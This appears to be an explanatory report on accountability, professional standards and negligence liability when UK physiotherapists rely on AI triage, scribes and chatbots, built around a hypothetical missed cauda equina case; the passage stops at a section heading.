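# Accountability and human review when physiotherapists use AI decision support

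## How do physiotherapists use AI, and what are they accountable for?

Physiotherapists assess and treat problems of movement, pain and physical function, mainly with exercise, advice and hands-on treatment. Their patients include people recovering from strokes, surgery and sports injuries. Much of their work is musculoskeletal, which means it concerns muscles, bones and joints, as with back pain. In the UK, only people registered with the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC) can legally use the title "physiotherapist". The HCPC sets their professional standards and can strike them off the register.

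Over the past few years, physiotherapists have begun using artificial intelligence (AI) software to write up consultations, sort patients by urgency, suggest diagnoses or draft exercise plans. They remain accountable for care decisions even where AI supports them, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) principles in action*, guidance from the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy, the profession's UK body and trade union. What this accountability involves depends on which decisions physiotherapists make and how much of each decision the software has already made for them.

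### Decisions without a doctor

In the NHS, some patients with musculoskeletal problems now see a physiotherapist for diagnosis without seeing a doctor first. The receptionist at their GP practice books them straight in with a first contact physiotherapist who works there. According to Homerton Healthcare's *First Contact Practitioner Service*, a page for patients in east London, this physiotherapist assesses and diagnoses, and may then give exercise advice, order blood tests, request medication, send the patient for an X-ray, MRI or ultrasound scan, or refer them to a hospital specialist. Withers (2019), who led the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy's work on introducing the role, included "screening for serious pathology" in the same session. The aim stated in the Society's *Principles of first contact physiotherapy* is to have this expertise at the start of the pathway, so that patients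 are diagnosed and referred onward sooner.

Patients can also bypass the GP practice. The NHS invites people with back pain, sciatica, arthritis and similar complaints to refer themselves to community services without a diagnosis. The government wants to expand self-referral. In *Musculoskeletal Disorders*, a written answer to Parliament, health minister Dalton (2026) promised that patients would soon be able to go directly to community services, and conceded that musculoskeletal waits were the highest of all community waits.

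Physiotherapy services that are short of staff and take referrals through online forms have a reason to let software read the forms first. Healthwatch's *NHS physiotherapy* (2026) reports that musculoskeletal problems account for an estimated 30% of GP appointments. It also describes severe workforce pressures and a growing use of digital triage, apps and telephone-first services.

### Red flags and cauda equina syndrome

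Most back pain is not dangerous, but a small number of people with it have a fracture, an infection, a cancer that has spread to the spine, or pressure on important nerves. Their first complaint is often the same as everyone else's. Clinicians look for red flags, which are symptoms or signs that may point to serious disease and call for further assessment. A GP who has already seen the patient has had a chance to notice any red flags, but when patients refer themselves, the physiotherapy service is the first to check for them, and that check may start with a web form.

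Cauda equina syndrome is the red-flag condition that physiotherapists treating back pain worry about most. The cauda equina is a bundle of nerves that runs down inside the spine from the end of the spinal cord, near the top of the lower back, and supplies the legs, bladder, bowel and genitals. Anything that squeezes these nerves, most often a large slipped disc, can stop them working. The warning symptoms include pain, numbness or weakness in both legs, numbness around the genitals and anus, new difficulty passing urine or sensing a full bladder, and loss of bowel control or sexual function.

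Suspected cauda equina syndrome is an emergency. The clinician sends the patient to hospital for an urgent MRI scan, and if it confirms the compression, surgeons usually operate as soon as they can. Delay can leave a person with permanent incontinence, loss of sexual function or weak legs. Severe pain and some strong painkillers can also make it hard to urinate, and many people who have an emergency scan do not have the syndrome. But a clinician cannot tell the two groups apart from a written description, so anyone with new bladder trouble and pain in both legs needs to be assessed the same day.

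### The tools

Triage means sorting patients by urgency and where they should go for care. A digital triage tool takes a questionnaire or a typed account and returns a category, such as emergency department, urgent appointment, routine physiotherapy or self-management (advice and exercises to follow at home). The published evidence for these tools in musculoskeletal care is poor. *Evidence for Digital Health Tools Designed to Support the Triage*, a scoping review covering primary, urgent and emergency care, found few tools made specifically for musculoskeletal conditions. Most of the tools reviewed performed badly on musculoskeletal patients, although some were already on sale and in use. A newer product might do better, but the reviewers also found performance "inconsistent and opaque", which is a problem for a service buying one.

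A related use is diagnostic suggestion, in which the software proposes one or more likely causes for the symptoms. General-purpose chatbots can do this even though they weren't built for physiotherapy, and researchers have begun to test them on it. For example, *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* evaluates two chatbots on outpatients with low back pain.

The same kind of chatbot can write an exercise plan. The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy considers this useful but warns that plans may be generic and overlook a patient's particular circumstances. It also warns of "hallucination", where the software produces false information or invents references. Other systems use patient data to predict recovery times or the risk of re-injury, and their predictions reflect any gaps and biases in that data.

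Movement analysis software uses a camera or wearable sensors to measure how a patient walks, squats or performs an exercise, and flags departures from what it classifies as normal. It may wrongly assess people whose bodies or movements differ from those in its training data, which is a problem in physiotherapy because patients often move unusually.

Physiotherapists also use ambient voice scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical record. In *Allied health professionals must be proactive and ‘seek out’ AI*, Efford and Winward (2025), two NHS physiotherapists who favour wider adoption, say scribes and triage systems could help to shorten waiting lists. Scribes count as administrative tools, which is probably fair most of the time, but the next clinician relies on the record. If a scribe mistranscribes a patient's words because of their accent, or omits a sentence about their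 bladder, that clinician gets an inaccurate account of the patient's condition.

### Informing, recommending and acting

Accountability depends less on the kind of tool than on its role in the decision. The Australian Physiotherapy Association's *Use of artificial intelligence in physiotherapy* (2026) defines the role of AI as being to "support, augment, or automate" parts of practice. These three categories come close to the distinction needed here, but the association does not specify where each begins.

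Software informs when it supplies a finding, such as a measurement of how far a knee bends or a summary of last month's notes, and leaves the clinician to decide what to do. It recommends when it names an action, such as discharging a patient, referring them, or starting particular exercises at a given load. The physiotherapist can accept or reject the recommendation, but starts with an answer already suggested. Software acts alone when its output takes effect without a clinician approving it, as when a patient completes a form and receives an exercise programme a minute later.

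AI decision support gives a clinician information or recommendations for a care decision, which the clinician can accept or reject. An autonomous AI service assesses or treats patients without a clinician approving each decision. The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy notes that some companies already use AI to deliver physiotherapy to whole populations of patients. App-based care in general is also spreading. Flok Health's back-pain app was in 11 NHS areas by February 2026, according to Health Tech World's *Flok Health announces digital physio expansion* (2026).

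A single product can play more than one of these parts. Russell, in *Accountability in the age of information*, gives the example of a platform that analyses a patient's gait after an injury. It informs by highlighting small deviations, then recommends a management plan with progressively harder exercises. If the clinic let the platform send those exercises straight to the patient's phone, the platform would also be acting, even if the underlying model stayed the same. Which parts a tool plays is largely up to the provider, meaning the NHS body, clinic or company that delivers the care and puts the tool into use.

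### How many physiotherapists use it

Nobody has a good UK figure for physiotherapists' use of AI. The best prospect is a survey that HCPC commissioned from Ipsos UK. HCPC's *New research into the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced the research on 23 July. It covers all 15 professions that HCPC regulates and includes focus groups and interviews as well as the survey. HCPC's *Share your insights on your use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives 18 September as the closing date and describes a representative, weighted sample, which should allow findings for each profession. By early December 2026, HCPC does not appear to have published the results or the information on safe and ethical AI use that it promised registrants for the autumn.

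Until then, the evidence comes from smaller or less representative surveys. The most relevant is *Allied health professional attitudes toward artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2026), which covers 162 people from nine professions at a regional UK research conference in 2025. More than half (54.9%) used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in their personal lives. Only 21.7% used AI professionally, mostly for administration. Fewer than a fifth were comfortable with AI making decisions about patient care, and 93.2% wanted to be able to override its recommendations. People who attend research and innovation conferences are probably keener on new technology than their colleagues, so professional use may have been lower than 21.7% among allied health professionals generally at the time. The published summary gives no separate figure for physiotherapists.

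TechRadar's *'Patients are ready for this'*, an August 2026 news story, reports a much higher figure, from a survey in which 90% of NHS staff used AI at work. The survey came from Heidi, a company that sells AI note-taking, so it is weak evidence for a claim about physiotherapists. Use has surely grown since 2025, and a survey that includes doctors and counts every AI scribe will also produce a higher figure than one limited to allied health professions.

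For physiotherapists alone, the most detailed figures are Italian. Deodato, Sabot and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge, use and perceptions of artificial intelligence Chatbots among Italian physiotherapists*, surveyed members of a national association between March and July 2024 and received 415 replies from 2,773 members. A third (33.1%) had used a chatbot in clinical practice. What they used it for is more telling than the total:

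| Main purposes of chatbot use | Share of all 415 respondents |
|---|---|
| Finding ways to treat the patient's problems | 12.8% |
| Finding answers to use in patient education | 11.1% |
| Taking a medical history | 8.7% |
| Interpreting clinical data, tests or assessments | 6.5% |
| Clinical reasoning | 3.4% |
| Functional diagnosis | 3.4% |
| Managing records | 2.7% |

The Italian respondents used chatbots most for treatment ideas and least for record-keeping, the reverse of the pattern at the British conference. Those with more than 21 years' experience were more likely to be frequent users, contrary to the usual assumption about age and technology, but this finding rests on only 36 respondents who said they used chatbots often or always. All of these figures are more than two years old, and the software has improved rapidly since.

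Training has lagged behind. The regulator, HCPC, surveyed people in their first year of practice for its *Year in registration survey 2025*. Only 11% agreed that their training had prepared them to use AI systems at work, and 63% disagreed. Only 10% said they had enough guidance from their employer. The response rate was 6% and the sample was not random, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but they are consistent with HCPC's comments on physiotherapists, which describe mixed optimism, low confidence and a clear lack of training. About a quarter of answers to the AI questions were "not applicable", which suggests that many new clinicians had not yet encountered AI at work.

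### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a woman with back pain refers herself to a physiotherapy service through its online form. She reports pain in both legs and, in a free-text box, new difficulty passing urine. An AI triage tool processes the form and rates her suitable for self-management. Her name and rating go onto a list of 40 patients awaiting approval, and a physiotherapist approves the rating.

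Her symptoms may indicate cauda equina syndrome, and she needs emergency assessment. A clinician accepted the tool's recommendation, so this is AI decision support as defined above, not an autonomous service. The example does not specify how long the physiotherapist had to review the list, or whether the screen showed the patient's own words or only the rating.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

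People will give different answers about who was responsible for that approval, partly because they mean different things by "responsible". The meaning shifts even within short official texts. In one statement, the Australian Physiotherapy Association gives physiotherapists "professional responsibility for the care provided" and "ultimate responsibility" for validating their use of AI. It also wants the people responsible for each phase of an AI system's life to be identifiable.

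In the simplest sense, being responsible for a task means having been assigned it. One person had the job of checking the ratings, another of writing the form, and perhaps a third of watching for ratings that went wrong. Rotas, job descriptions and local procedures may or may not make clear who has each task.

Professional accountability is a registered clinician's duty to justify decisions to patients, an employer and the regulator, even if the clinician did not do all the work behind them. A physiotherapist who signs off an assistant's exercise plan must be able to explain why it was suitable, and the Chartered Society applies the same principle to software. Russell goes further and argues that technology often increases the clinician's responsibility, because the clinician must now justify decisions shaped by a system whose reasoning may be hidden.

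Liability is a legal obligation to pay someone compensation for harm. An organisation may pay it instead of the clinician. The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy describes liability for AI use as "emerging and not fully established" and says those who might be liable include app developers, clinicians, manufacturers and patients who do not use an app as instructed. A manufacturer here is the company legally responsible for an AI product on the market.

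The remaining sense of accountability is responsibility for correcting the system so that the next patient with the same symptoms gets a different rating. This requires the power to change the software, the questions on the form, or the number of cases on a reviewer's list. The manufacturer controls the software, and the provider usually controls the number of cases. The physiotherapist who approved the rating can report the problem, and may have a professional duty to, but probably cannot change any of the three. Russell describes developers, healthcare organisations, regulators and patients as forming a "shared safety net" with the clinician as the central decision-maker, but in this example the clinician has the least power to correct the system.

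## What do professional standards require of a physiotherapist who uses AI?

The physiotherapist who approved the self-management rating answers to HCPC and probably asks the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy for advice. *HCPC fitness to practise proceedings*, a Lexis+ practice note for lawyers, explains that HCPC is the statutory regulator under the Health Professions Order 2001. HCPC's standards bind every physiotherapist in the UK. The Chartered Society is a professional body and trade union with voluntary membership, and it cannot stop anyone from practising.

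The Society's AI principles are advice for employers as well as members, and each reader decides which ones apply. They could still count in a dispute, since a panel judging a physiotherapist's conduct can consider what the profession's own body recommended. They are also more specific about AI than anything the HCPC requires of physiotherapists in practice.

### The Chartered Society's principles

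Six of the Chartered Society's 46 principles apply most directly to a physiotherapist's own decisions. Under principle 19, on clinical accountability, the physiotherapist remains accountable for care decisions that AI supports. If a tool recommends discharging a patient with a stiff shoulder and the physiotherapist agrees, the notes should give clinical reasons and not just the tool's recommendation. For instance, they could record that the patient can reach overhead again and knows what to do if the stiffness returns.

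Principle 5 extends this accountability from individual care to the way a service runs. It also calls for a clear route to human review and explanation, especially where a decision is complex, contested or affects safety. The Society does not say who must set up that route. A clinic owner can set aside time each day for reviews. An employed physiotherapist usually can't, but can find out whether a route exists, use it if it does, and object if it doesn't.

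Under the safety principle (16), tools should comply with medical device regulations and include clear routes for escalation to a human. Physiotherapists should also be confident that their tools meet safety standards, which is hard for a clinician to establish alone. In an ordinary clinic, this probably means reading what the manufacturer says the tool is for, asking the manager for evidence that somebody assessed it, and knowing whom to call when an output looks dangerous. For the NHS in England, the Society points to the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a set of checks for buyers of health technology. A physiotherapist who uses a free chatbot is unlikely to find any such assessment of it.

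Under principle 20, physiotherapists should use AI only within their personal scope of practice, meaning the work they have the training and skill to do safely. Someone who treats knees and backs should not ask a chatbot for a breathing programme for a child with cystic fibrosis, because they could not tell a good programme from a bad one. The principle also requires physiotherapists to know enough to interpret the output. One who knows a great deal about back pain may still not know how to interpret a 30% predicted risk of re-injury.

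The principle on clinical reasoning (21) protects the physiotherapist's freedom to depart from an AI tool's recommendation. For example, a tool might propose gym sessions for a man who cares for his wife and cannot leave the house. The physiotherapist should be able to replace them with home exercises, which is possible only if the software allows changes and the physiotherapist's manager accepts them.

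Finally, the Society asks physiotherapists to understand digital safety risks and recognise incorrect outputs, technical failures and poor data (principle 22). Some failures are obvious, as when a walking frame blocks the camera's view of a leg and a mobile knee is recorded as barely bending, but plausible mistakes are much harder to recognise. The Society separately asks services to have a process for reporting and responding to these risks (principle 15), without which a physiotherapist who spots a fault has nowhere to report it.

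### HCPC's standards

HCPC has two main sets of standards for physiotherapists. The standards of proficiency describe what they must know and be able to do, which includes using digital technology appropriate to their practice and justifying their own decisions. The standards of conduct, performance and ethics describe how they must behave, whatever tools they use. HCPC revised the conduct standards in 2024 and uses them to assess concerns about registrants, according to the law firm RPC's *HCPC’s revised standards of conduct, performance, and ethics take effect*.

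Registrants must keep within the limits of their knowledge and skills. CLEAR's *UK guidance on regulation of advanced practice* reports HCPC's position that the same standards apply regardless of job title or seniority. An advanced practitioner who orders scans therefore has no more freedom than a newly qualified physiotherapist to rely on an AI tool for work beyond their own knowledge and skills.

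The HCPC also requires registrants to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of harm. Registrants may delegate work only to someone with the knowledge, skills and experience to do it safely, and must continue to supervise that person. The word "someone" suggests that the HCPC meant people, so the delegation standard applies to software only by analogy.

Records must be full, clear and accurate, and AI can undermine this. *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a social worker with a high caseload uses a transcription tool, which wrongly records that a client, Kai, has had suicidal thoughts. The social worker scans the text for a couple of minutes and submits it as the official record. The entry triggers an urgent mental health assessment that Kai finds distressing and does not need.

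The scenario comes from a workshop that the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees HCPC and nine other regulators, commissioned in February 2026. Participants thought existing duties covered it, because professionals have long dictated notes for other people to type and have always had to check them before signing. The same duty applies to notes written by AI, but checking them may be harder. A typist who mishears a word often leaves a sentence that looks odd, whereas an AI scribe can write a fluent sentence about something nobody said.

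A physiotherapist who has concerns about patients' safety must report them promptly and take them further if nothing happens. Under HCPC's duty of candour, physiotherapists must also tell patients when something has gone wrong with their care, apologise, put it right where possible and explain what happened. In the worked example, the woman with back pain should learn that her rating was wrong and that a physiotherapist approved it. The physiotherapist can explain the approval, but may need the manufacturer's help to explain the rating.

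### HCPC's guidance on AI

HCPC's published guidance on AI is about education. It issued guidance for education providers in 2024, and in February HCPC (2026) and four other regulators issued a joint statement on academic integrity, accountability, AI literacy and preparing students to use AI at work. HCPC has promised information for physiotherapists already in practice in the autumn, but apparently hasn't published it yet. It plans to include this information in its "meeting our standards" resources, so the information will probably explain existing duties and add no new ones.

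Osteopaths, who treat many of the same back problems as physiotherapists, get better guidance on AI from their regulator. The General Osteopathic Council's *Joint statement on use of AI in health and care professional education* links to the council's wider guidance on using AI.

In the Professional Standards Authority's *Joint Statement of Intent* (2026), the PSA, all ten regulators it oversees and 28 voluntary registers it accredits set out plans for shared principles on how professionals use AI. *Pharmacy regulator among health bodies committing to joint guidance on AI regulations* (Bone, 2026) dates the statement to 17 September and describes the planned principles as "high-level". Because the principles have to cover pharmacists, paramedics and physiotherapists, they are unlikely to include instructions for specific tasks such as checking a triage list.

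The government is also changing the wider rules on healthcare AI. It has accepted all 44 recommendations of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, according to the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy's *Government backs AI Commission recommendations, shaped with CSP input* (2026).

### Fitness to practise

The HCPC enforces its standards through well-established fitness-to-practise proceedings. Smith and colleagues note that there is no case law yet on professionals' accountability for using AI in health and social care, so nobody can be sure how a panel would treat its use.

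Suppose the woman in the worked example loses bladder control permanently and complains to HCPC. HCPC first considers whether her complaint, if true, could mean that a registrant is unfit to practise without restriction. HCPC would close a complaint only about the software at this stage, because it has no power over manufacturers or providers. Its power extends to any registered physiotherapist involved, which could include the manager who decided that one person would approve 40 ratings at a time.

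If the complaint passes this first test, HCPC investigates. It collects the clinical record and statements from those involved, and the physiotherapist can respond. The best evidence in this case may be the software's logs, which could show what appeared on the screen, how long each approval took and which version of the tool was running. The provider or manufacturer probably holds them, so the physiotherapist would need to ask for them early. If HCPC thinks patients are at risk in the meantime, it can ask a panel for an interim order restricting or suspending the physiotherapist's practice.

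A panel then decides on paper whether there is a realistic prospect of proving the case. If there is, a different panel holds a hearing, where HCPC has to prove the facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning they are more likely than not to be true. The panel then decides whether those facts amount to misconduct or lack of competence. Misconduct has to be serious, and a single careless mistake often isn't serious enough, though a grave one can be. Before finding a lack of competence, a panel would normally want to see a fair sample of the person's work.

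The circumstances of the approval would matter a great deal. If the screen showed the patients' own words and the physiotherapist approved all 40 ratings in five minutes, an average of seven and a half seconds each, that would be very hard to defend, since every physiotherapist should recognise the woman's symptoms as red flags. If the screen showed only names and ratings, and the physiotherapist had twice warned the manager about this, the case against them would be much weaker. The panel might still ask why the physiotherapist kept approving ratings they could not check.

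If the panel finds misconduct, it must then decide whether the physiotherapist's fitness to practise is currently impaired. A physiotherapist who has understood the mistake, reported the fault and changed how they work has a good chance of showing that they are safe. The panel also considers public confidence in the profession, so these steps are not always enough. If it finds impairment, it can take no further action, issue a caution, impose conditions, suspend the physiotherapist for up to a year or strike them off. If the only ground is lack of competence, the panel can strike them off only after two continuous years of suspension or conditions.

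The physiotherapist can appeal to the courts, and the Professional Standards Authority can refer a decision to them if it thinks the outcome fails to protect the public. None of this gives the patient compensation, which depends on the law of liability.

Some participants in the PSA's workshop wanted to separate responsibility from blame. They thought a professional working under pressure from the system could be responsible for an error without deserving a sanction. HCPC's procedure allows this, because a panel can find that a physiotherapist made the mistake but that there was no misconduct or no current impairment. However, the physiotherapist may have spent many months under investigation by then.

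### Australia, Canada and World Physiotherapy

Australia, like the UK, has separate professional and regulatory bodies for physiotherapists. The Australian Physiotherapy Association published its statement on AI in August 2026 and defers to guidance from the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra), the national regulator, where the two conflict. The association wants physiotherapists to use a tool only for the purpose it was validated for, to stop relying on it if its outputs prove unreliable, and not to pass off AI-generated content as entirely their own.

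Australian physiotherapists must decide whether an AI tool suits the patient even if the country's medical device regulator has approved it, according to the Australian Physiotherapy Association's *AI in healthcare*, an article on Ahpra's principles. Russell explains that such approval shows only that a tool meets minimum safety and quality standards. The article adds that somebody must test tools to ensure they are fit for purpose. A large hospital might manage that, but a clinic with two physiotherapists lacks the patients and expertise for a proper trial.

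Canada's provinces regulate physiotherapy separately. The regulators in Ontario and Manitoba have published AI guidance, and both say it creates no new requirements. The College of Physiotherapists of Ontario holds physiotherapists responsible for the accuracy of what they enter into AI tools and for verifying outputs before using them in care, even when the workplace chose the tool. The College recognises that AI may run unnoticed inside other software, so it expects physiotherapists to know, "to the extent possible", when they are using it.

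Ontario suggests a quick check of whether the output makes sense alongside the physiotherapist's own assessment of the patient. This works well for an exercise plan after an appointment, but not for a self-referral list, because nobody has assessed those patients yet.

The College of Physiotherapists of Manitoba's *Guideline for Physiotherapists on the Implementation of AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) is more precise about records. Physiotherapists must verify AI-generated content before it enters the patient's record, and must not use it as their only source or treat it as final. They should note which technology helped to write the entry, and keep the full recording or transcript. In a case like Kai's, the transcript would let an investigator compare the patient's words with the summary. The college also expects them to make reasonable efforts to identify bias before using a tool on patients,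 which few clinicians could do without data from the manufacturer.

World Physiotherapy, the profession's global body, cannot discipline anyone. Its *Ethical principles and the responsibilities of physiotherapists and member organisations* (2022) leaves complaints and sanctions to national associations and regulators. After a summit in Taipei in October 2026, the organisation produced eight principles on AI, whose themes include accountability, transparency and professional capability. According to its *Responsible use of AI in physiotherapy*, member organisations may use the principles to inform their own approach, subject to local law.

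All these bodies reject the idea that AI takes over any of the physiotherapist's accountability. Most of them also rely on duties that existed before AI. Their texts differ more in legal force and in what they expect a physiotherapist to check:

| Body | Status of its text | What it asks about checking |
|---|---|---|
| HCPC (UK) | Binding standards | Nothing specific to AI in practice so far |
| Chartered Society of Physiotherapy (UK) | Professional body's advice | Recognise incorrect outputs; have a clear route to human review |
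| Australian Physiotherapy Association | Professional body's statement, second to Ahpra's guidance | Validate the use of AI; stop relying on unreliable tools |
| College of Physiotherapists of Ontario | Regulator's guidance on existing duties | Verify outputs before using them in care |
| College of Physiotherapists of Manitoba | Regulator's guidance on existing duties | Verify content before it enters the record |

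### Is AI like a support worker?

The College of Physiotherapists of Manitoba invites physiotherapists to think of AI as a "digital support worker". On this view, physiotherapists would not give AI a task in an area where they lack competence themselves, and could not rely on it to make clinical decisions. Ontario recommends treating AI much like a supervised student or assistant. Physiotherapists already work this way with support workers, who lead exercise classes or help patients walk after surgery while the physiotherapist remains accountable for assigning the task.

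It is a good guide to what a physiotherapist should hand over, but less helpful on how to supervise the work afterwards, because supervision depends on things that people can do and software mostly can't.

When a support worker reports that a patient could not manage the stairs, the physiotherapist can ask what happened and learn that the patient was dizzy. Some AI tools give no explanation for their recommendations. A chatbot will give reasons if asked, but it generates them in the same way as the rest of its text, and they may not reflect what led to the recommendation.

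A support worker who learns from a correction will usually do the task better next time, but if a physiotherapist corrects an AI-written exercise plan, the next patient's plan may contain the same mistake unless someone changes the tool's settings or the manufacturer updates it. An update can also make a tool worse without anyone in the clinic noticing. Ontario advises physiotherapists to watch for changes in performance over time, but each physiotherapist sees only a few of a tool's outputs.

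Supervisors rely on support workers to be careful when nobody is watching, and conscience and the risk of discipline or dismissal give support workers reason to be. An employer can withdraw software, but software has neither motive. A support worker who hears a patient mention new trouble passing urine may fetch the physiotherapist without being told to. A triage tool alerts the physiotherapist only if its designers have provided for this and it recognises the symptom.

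Software has some advantages over a new assistant. It doesn't get tired towards the end of a shift, and a provider can run a triage tool on a thousand old referrals before it handles new patients, which would be impossible with an assistant. But the provider has to organise that testing, and comparing software to an assistant directs attention to the individual physiotherapist.

The worked example has a more basic problem. Delegation starts with a physiotherapist choosing to hand over a task they could have kept, but here the provider put the tool at the start of the pathway and the physiotherapist received a list of its decisions. That is closer to countersigning the work of an assistant whom somebody else hired and the physiotherapist has never met.

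### How much checking is enough?

Professional bodies tell physiotherapists to verify, validate or oversee what AI produces, but they don't say how thoroughly. The PSA's workshop came closest to saying. Smith and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a professional to make sure a tool is approved for its intended use, follow the guidance on using it, examine the output for "face validity" (whether it looks reasonable) and report errors. These are ideas for regulators to explore and are not binding. The 38 people at the workshop included 17 service users and 16 people from regulators, but professionals who use AI were not represented.

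The first of these checks would prevent some errors with little effort. In another workshop scenario, a student nurse uses a monitoring system designed for adults on a four-year-old who has fainted. The child's heart rate is too low for her age but normal for an adult, so the system raises no alarm. Checking which patients the system was designed for could have prevented this.

Face validity is a weaker safeguard. It might have worked in Kai's case, because the social worker had been in the conversation and needed only to read the summary properly. But "self-management" looks like a reasonable rating for someone with back pain, and the physiotherapist can see that it is wrong only by reading what the patient wrote. A useful check for triage therefore has to compare the output with the information that went into it.

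Checking AI output for 40 patients takes 80 minutes at two minutes each, but just over 13 minutes at 20 seconds each. A physiotherapist could describe either as verification. Regulators have some reason not to set a minimum time, because a suggested stretch needs less scrutiny than a decision not to see a patient. Some workshop participants doubted that anyone could write blanket guidance on responsibility when tools and professions differ so much. But without any minimum, a panel may decide how much checking was enough only after a patient has been harmed.

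Participants also worried that employers would use the time AI saves to book more patients. Smith and colleagues warn of a "perfect storm" when professionals have to use AI, lack the power to challenge it and remain fully responsible for the result. One workshop group thought guidance could help professionals resist this pressure, because they could show it to an employer who allows too little time for checks. The HCPC could include such guidance in the AI information it has promised, for example by telling registrants not to approve a triage rating unless they have read the patient's own account.

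## Who is legally liable when AI-informed care causes harm?

If the woman in the worked example never regains bladder control, she will have to bring a civil claim to get compensation. In an NHS service, she would almost certainly claim against the trust rather than the physiotherapist personally, and the trust's indemnity scheme would pay if she won.

An injured patient would normally claim in negligence. They would have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by falling below a reasonable standard, that the breach caused their injury, and that the injury led to a loss. If they cannot prove all of these, the claim fails, however badly the AI tool performed.

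### No decided case on AI

No UK court appears to have published a judgment on whether a clinician was negligent in following or rejecting AI advice. According to Mondaq's July 2026 article *Doctors, bots and the buck*, the lack of such cases means that doctors, NHS trusts and manufacturers do not know what standard of care they have to meet. The law firm Kennedys reports in *The NHS, healthtech and legal risk* that patients are already claiming against NHS trusts for harm they blame on AI failures. But most clinical negligence claims settle, so it could be years before one produces a judgment.

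In the meantime, the best guide is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a Legal Statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. The Taskforce is an industry-led group, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, that promotes the use of English law for new technology. In the statement, Lavy, Munden and colleagues explain how existing law applies when AI causes harm that nobody intended, and conclude that English law can cope without special rules for AI.

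The statement is not binding, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that courts will find it persuasive. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The AI statement covers only England and Wales. Scotland has its own law of negligence, with a similar test for professionals.

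### Duty of care

Physiotherapists owe a duty of care to the patients they treat, and defendants rarely dispute it. The woman with back pain has never spoken to a physiotherapist, but the one who approved her rating very probably owed her a duty by then, because the approval was a clinical decision about a particular patient.

The provider's duty probably began earlier, when she sent the form. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), an emergency department receptionist gave a man with a head injury a misleading waiting time, and he went home. The Supreme Court held that he had become the hospital's patient once the receptionist had taken his details and booked him in. A patient who has completed a self-referral form is in much the same position.

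The manufacturer's duty depends on what it sells. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the statement, which he helped to advise on. A company that develops a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm caused by its carelessness. A company that builds a general-purpose model usually won't be liable for uses it could not foresee, or that others have not tested enough.

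A company that sells a triage tool for back pain can easily foresee that patients could be harmed if the tool misses new bladder problems. The company behind a general chatbot can more plausibly argue that it could not foresee such harm, but that argument has weakened because it is now common knowledge that people ask chatbots about their health.

### Breach

Courts judge professionals by the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. A physiotherapist is not negligent if a responsible body of physiotherapists would have acted in the same way, even if others would have acted differently. As Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* explains, the Bolitho case later added a limit: the supporting opinion must be logically defensible. A judge can therefore reject a practice that plenty of experts defend. (What clinicians must tell patients about risks is a matter for consent law,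 which has a different test.)

Using AI does not change the test for negligence. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Taskforce expects courts to hear expert evidence about what a reasonable professional would have done, and to treat reasonable care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". That evidence includes guidance from regulators and professional bodies, so the Chartered Society's principles could be relevant even though they are not binding. Professionals risk a finding of negligence if they use an unsuitable tool, don't understand it well enough or don't properly check its output.

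In the worked example, liability is easy to decide if the physiotherapist's screen showed the patient's own words. No responsible body of physiotherapists would leave someone with pain in both legs and new difficulty passing urine to manage at home, and the tool's rating would not be a defence for doing so.

If the screen showed only a name and a rating, the physiotherapist might find an expert to say that competent colleagues approve such lists every day because their employers require it. Under Bolitho, a court can reject that evidence if the practice has no logical defence. It is hard to think of one for approving ratings without seeing what the patients wrote, since the approval could hardly catch a mistake. A court would probably find that somebody was careless, but it might put most of the fault on whoever designed the process.

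Courts have plenty of experience with missed red flags. Yip (2019) found a GP at an out-of-hours surgery in Grimsby negligent for missing the warning signs of cauda equina syndrome (Penningtons Manches Cooper, *Court finds GP negligent for failing to identify red flag signs*). Physiotherapists face such claims less often. *Medicolegal litigation of UK physiotherapists in relation to cauda equina syndrome* used freedom of information requests to identify 2,496 UK claims about the syndrome between 2012 and 2020, of which 51 (2%) concerned physiotherapists. That number could rise now that more patients see a physiotherapist first.

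*Physiotherapists fail to refer for MRI leading to permanent cauda equina syndrome*, by the solicitors JMW, describes a claim involving two physiotherapists who saw the same man on the same day. He told the first that he had had a bowel accident that morning. According to JMW, the first physiotherapist recorded his leg pain and groin numbness but did not recognise them as red flags, and the second noted the same symptoms and did not refer him either. The claim was worth £1.75 million. JMW acted for the patient, so this is one side's account, but it shows that clinicians can record red flags and still miss their significance when no AI is involved.

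An online form helps the patient prove what she reported. The woman with back pain typed her symptoms into a box, so if the provider has kept the form, nobody can argue that she never mentioned her bladder. By contrast, in Charman (2025) the court spent 12 days hearing a cauda equina claim about a face-to-face consultation with a GP more than six years earlier. Memories fade over that time, and a GP's notes may be brief.

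Clyde & Co recommends that clinicians who consult chatbots record why they used the tool, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. This is sensible for an occasional difficult case, but a clinician couldn't do it for 40 triage ratings in one sitting.

### Could it be negligent not to use AI?

The Taskforce thinks a clinician could breach their duty by not using AI. Its example is a radiologist who does not use an AI system that is good at finding cancerous tumours, even though competent radiologists are using it and there is no logical reason not to.

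Physiotherapists currently face only a remote risk of liability for not using AI tools. The scoping review of musculoskeletal triage tools found that most of them performed badly, so a responsible body of physiotherapists could easily justify doing without them. The risk would become real if a tool proved much better than clinicians at spotting cauda equina syndrome and most services adopted it. A physiotherapist who ignores a warning from a tool their service already uses is in a weaker position, because they would have to explain why they dismissed information they had.

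### Causation and loss

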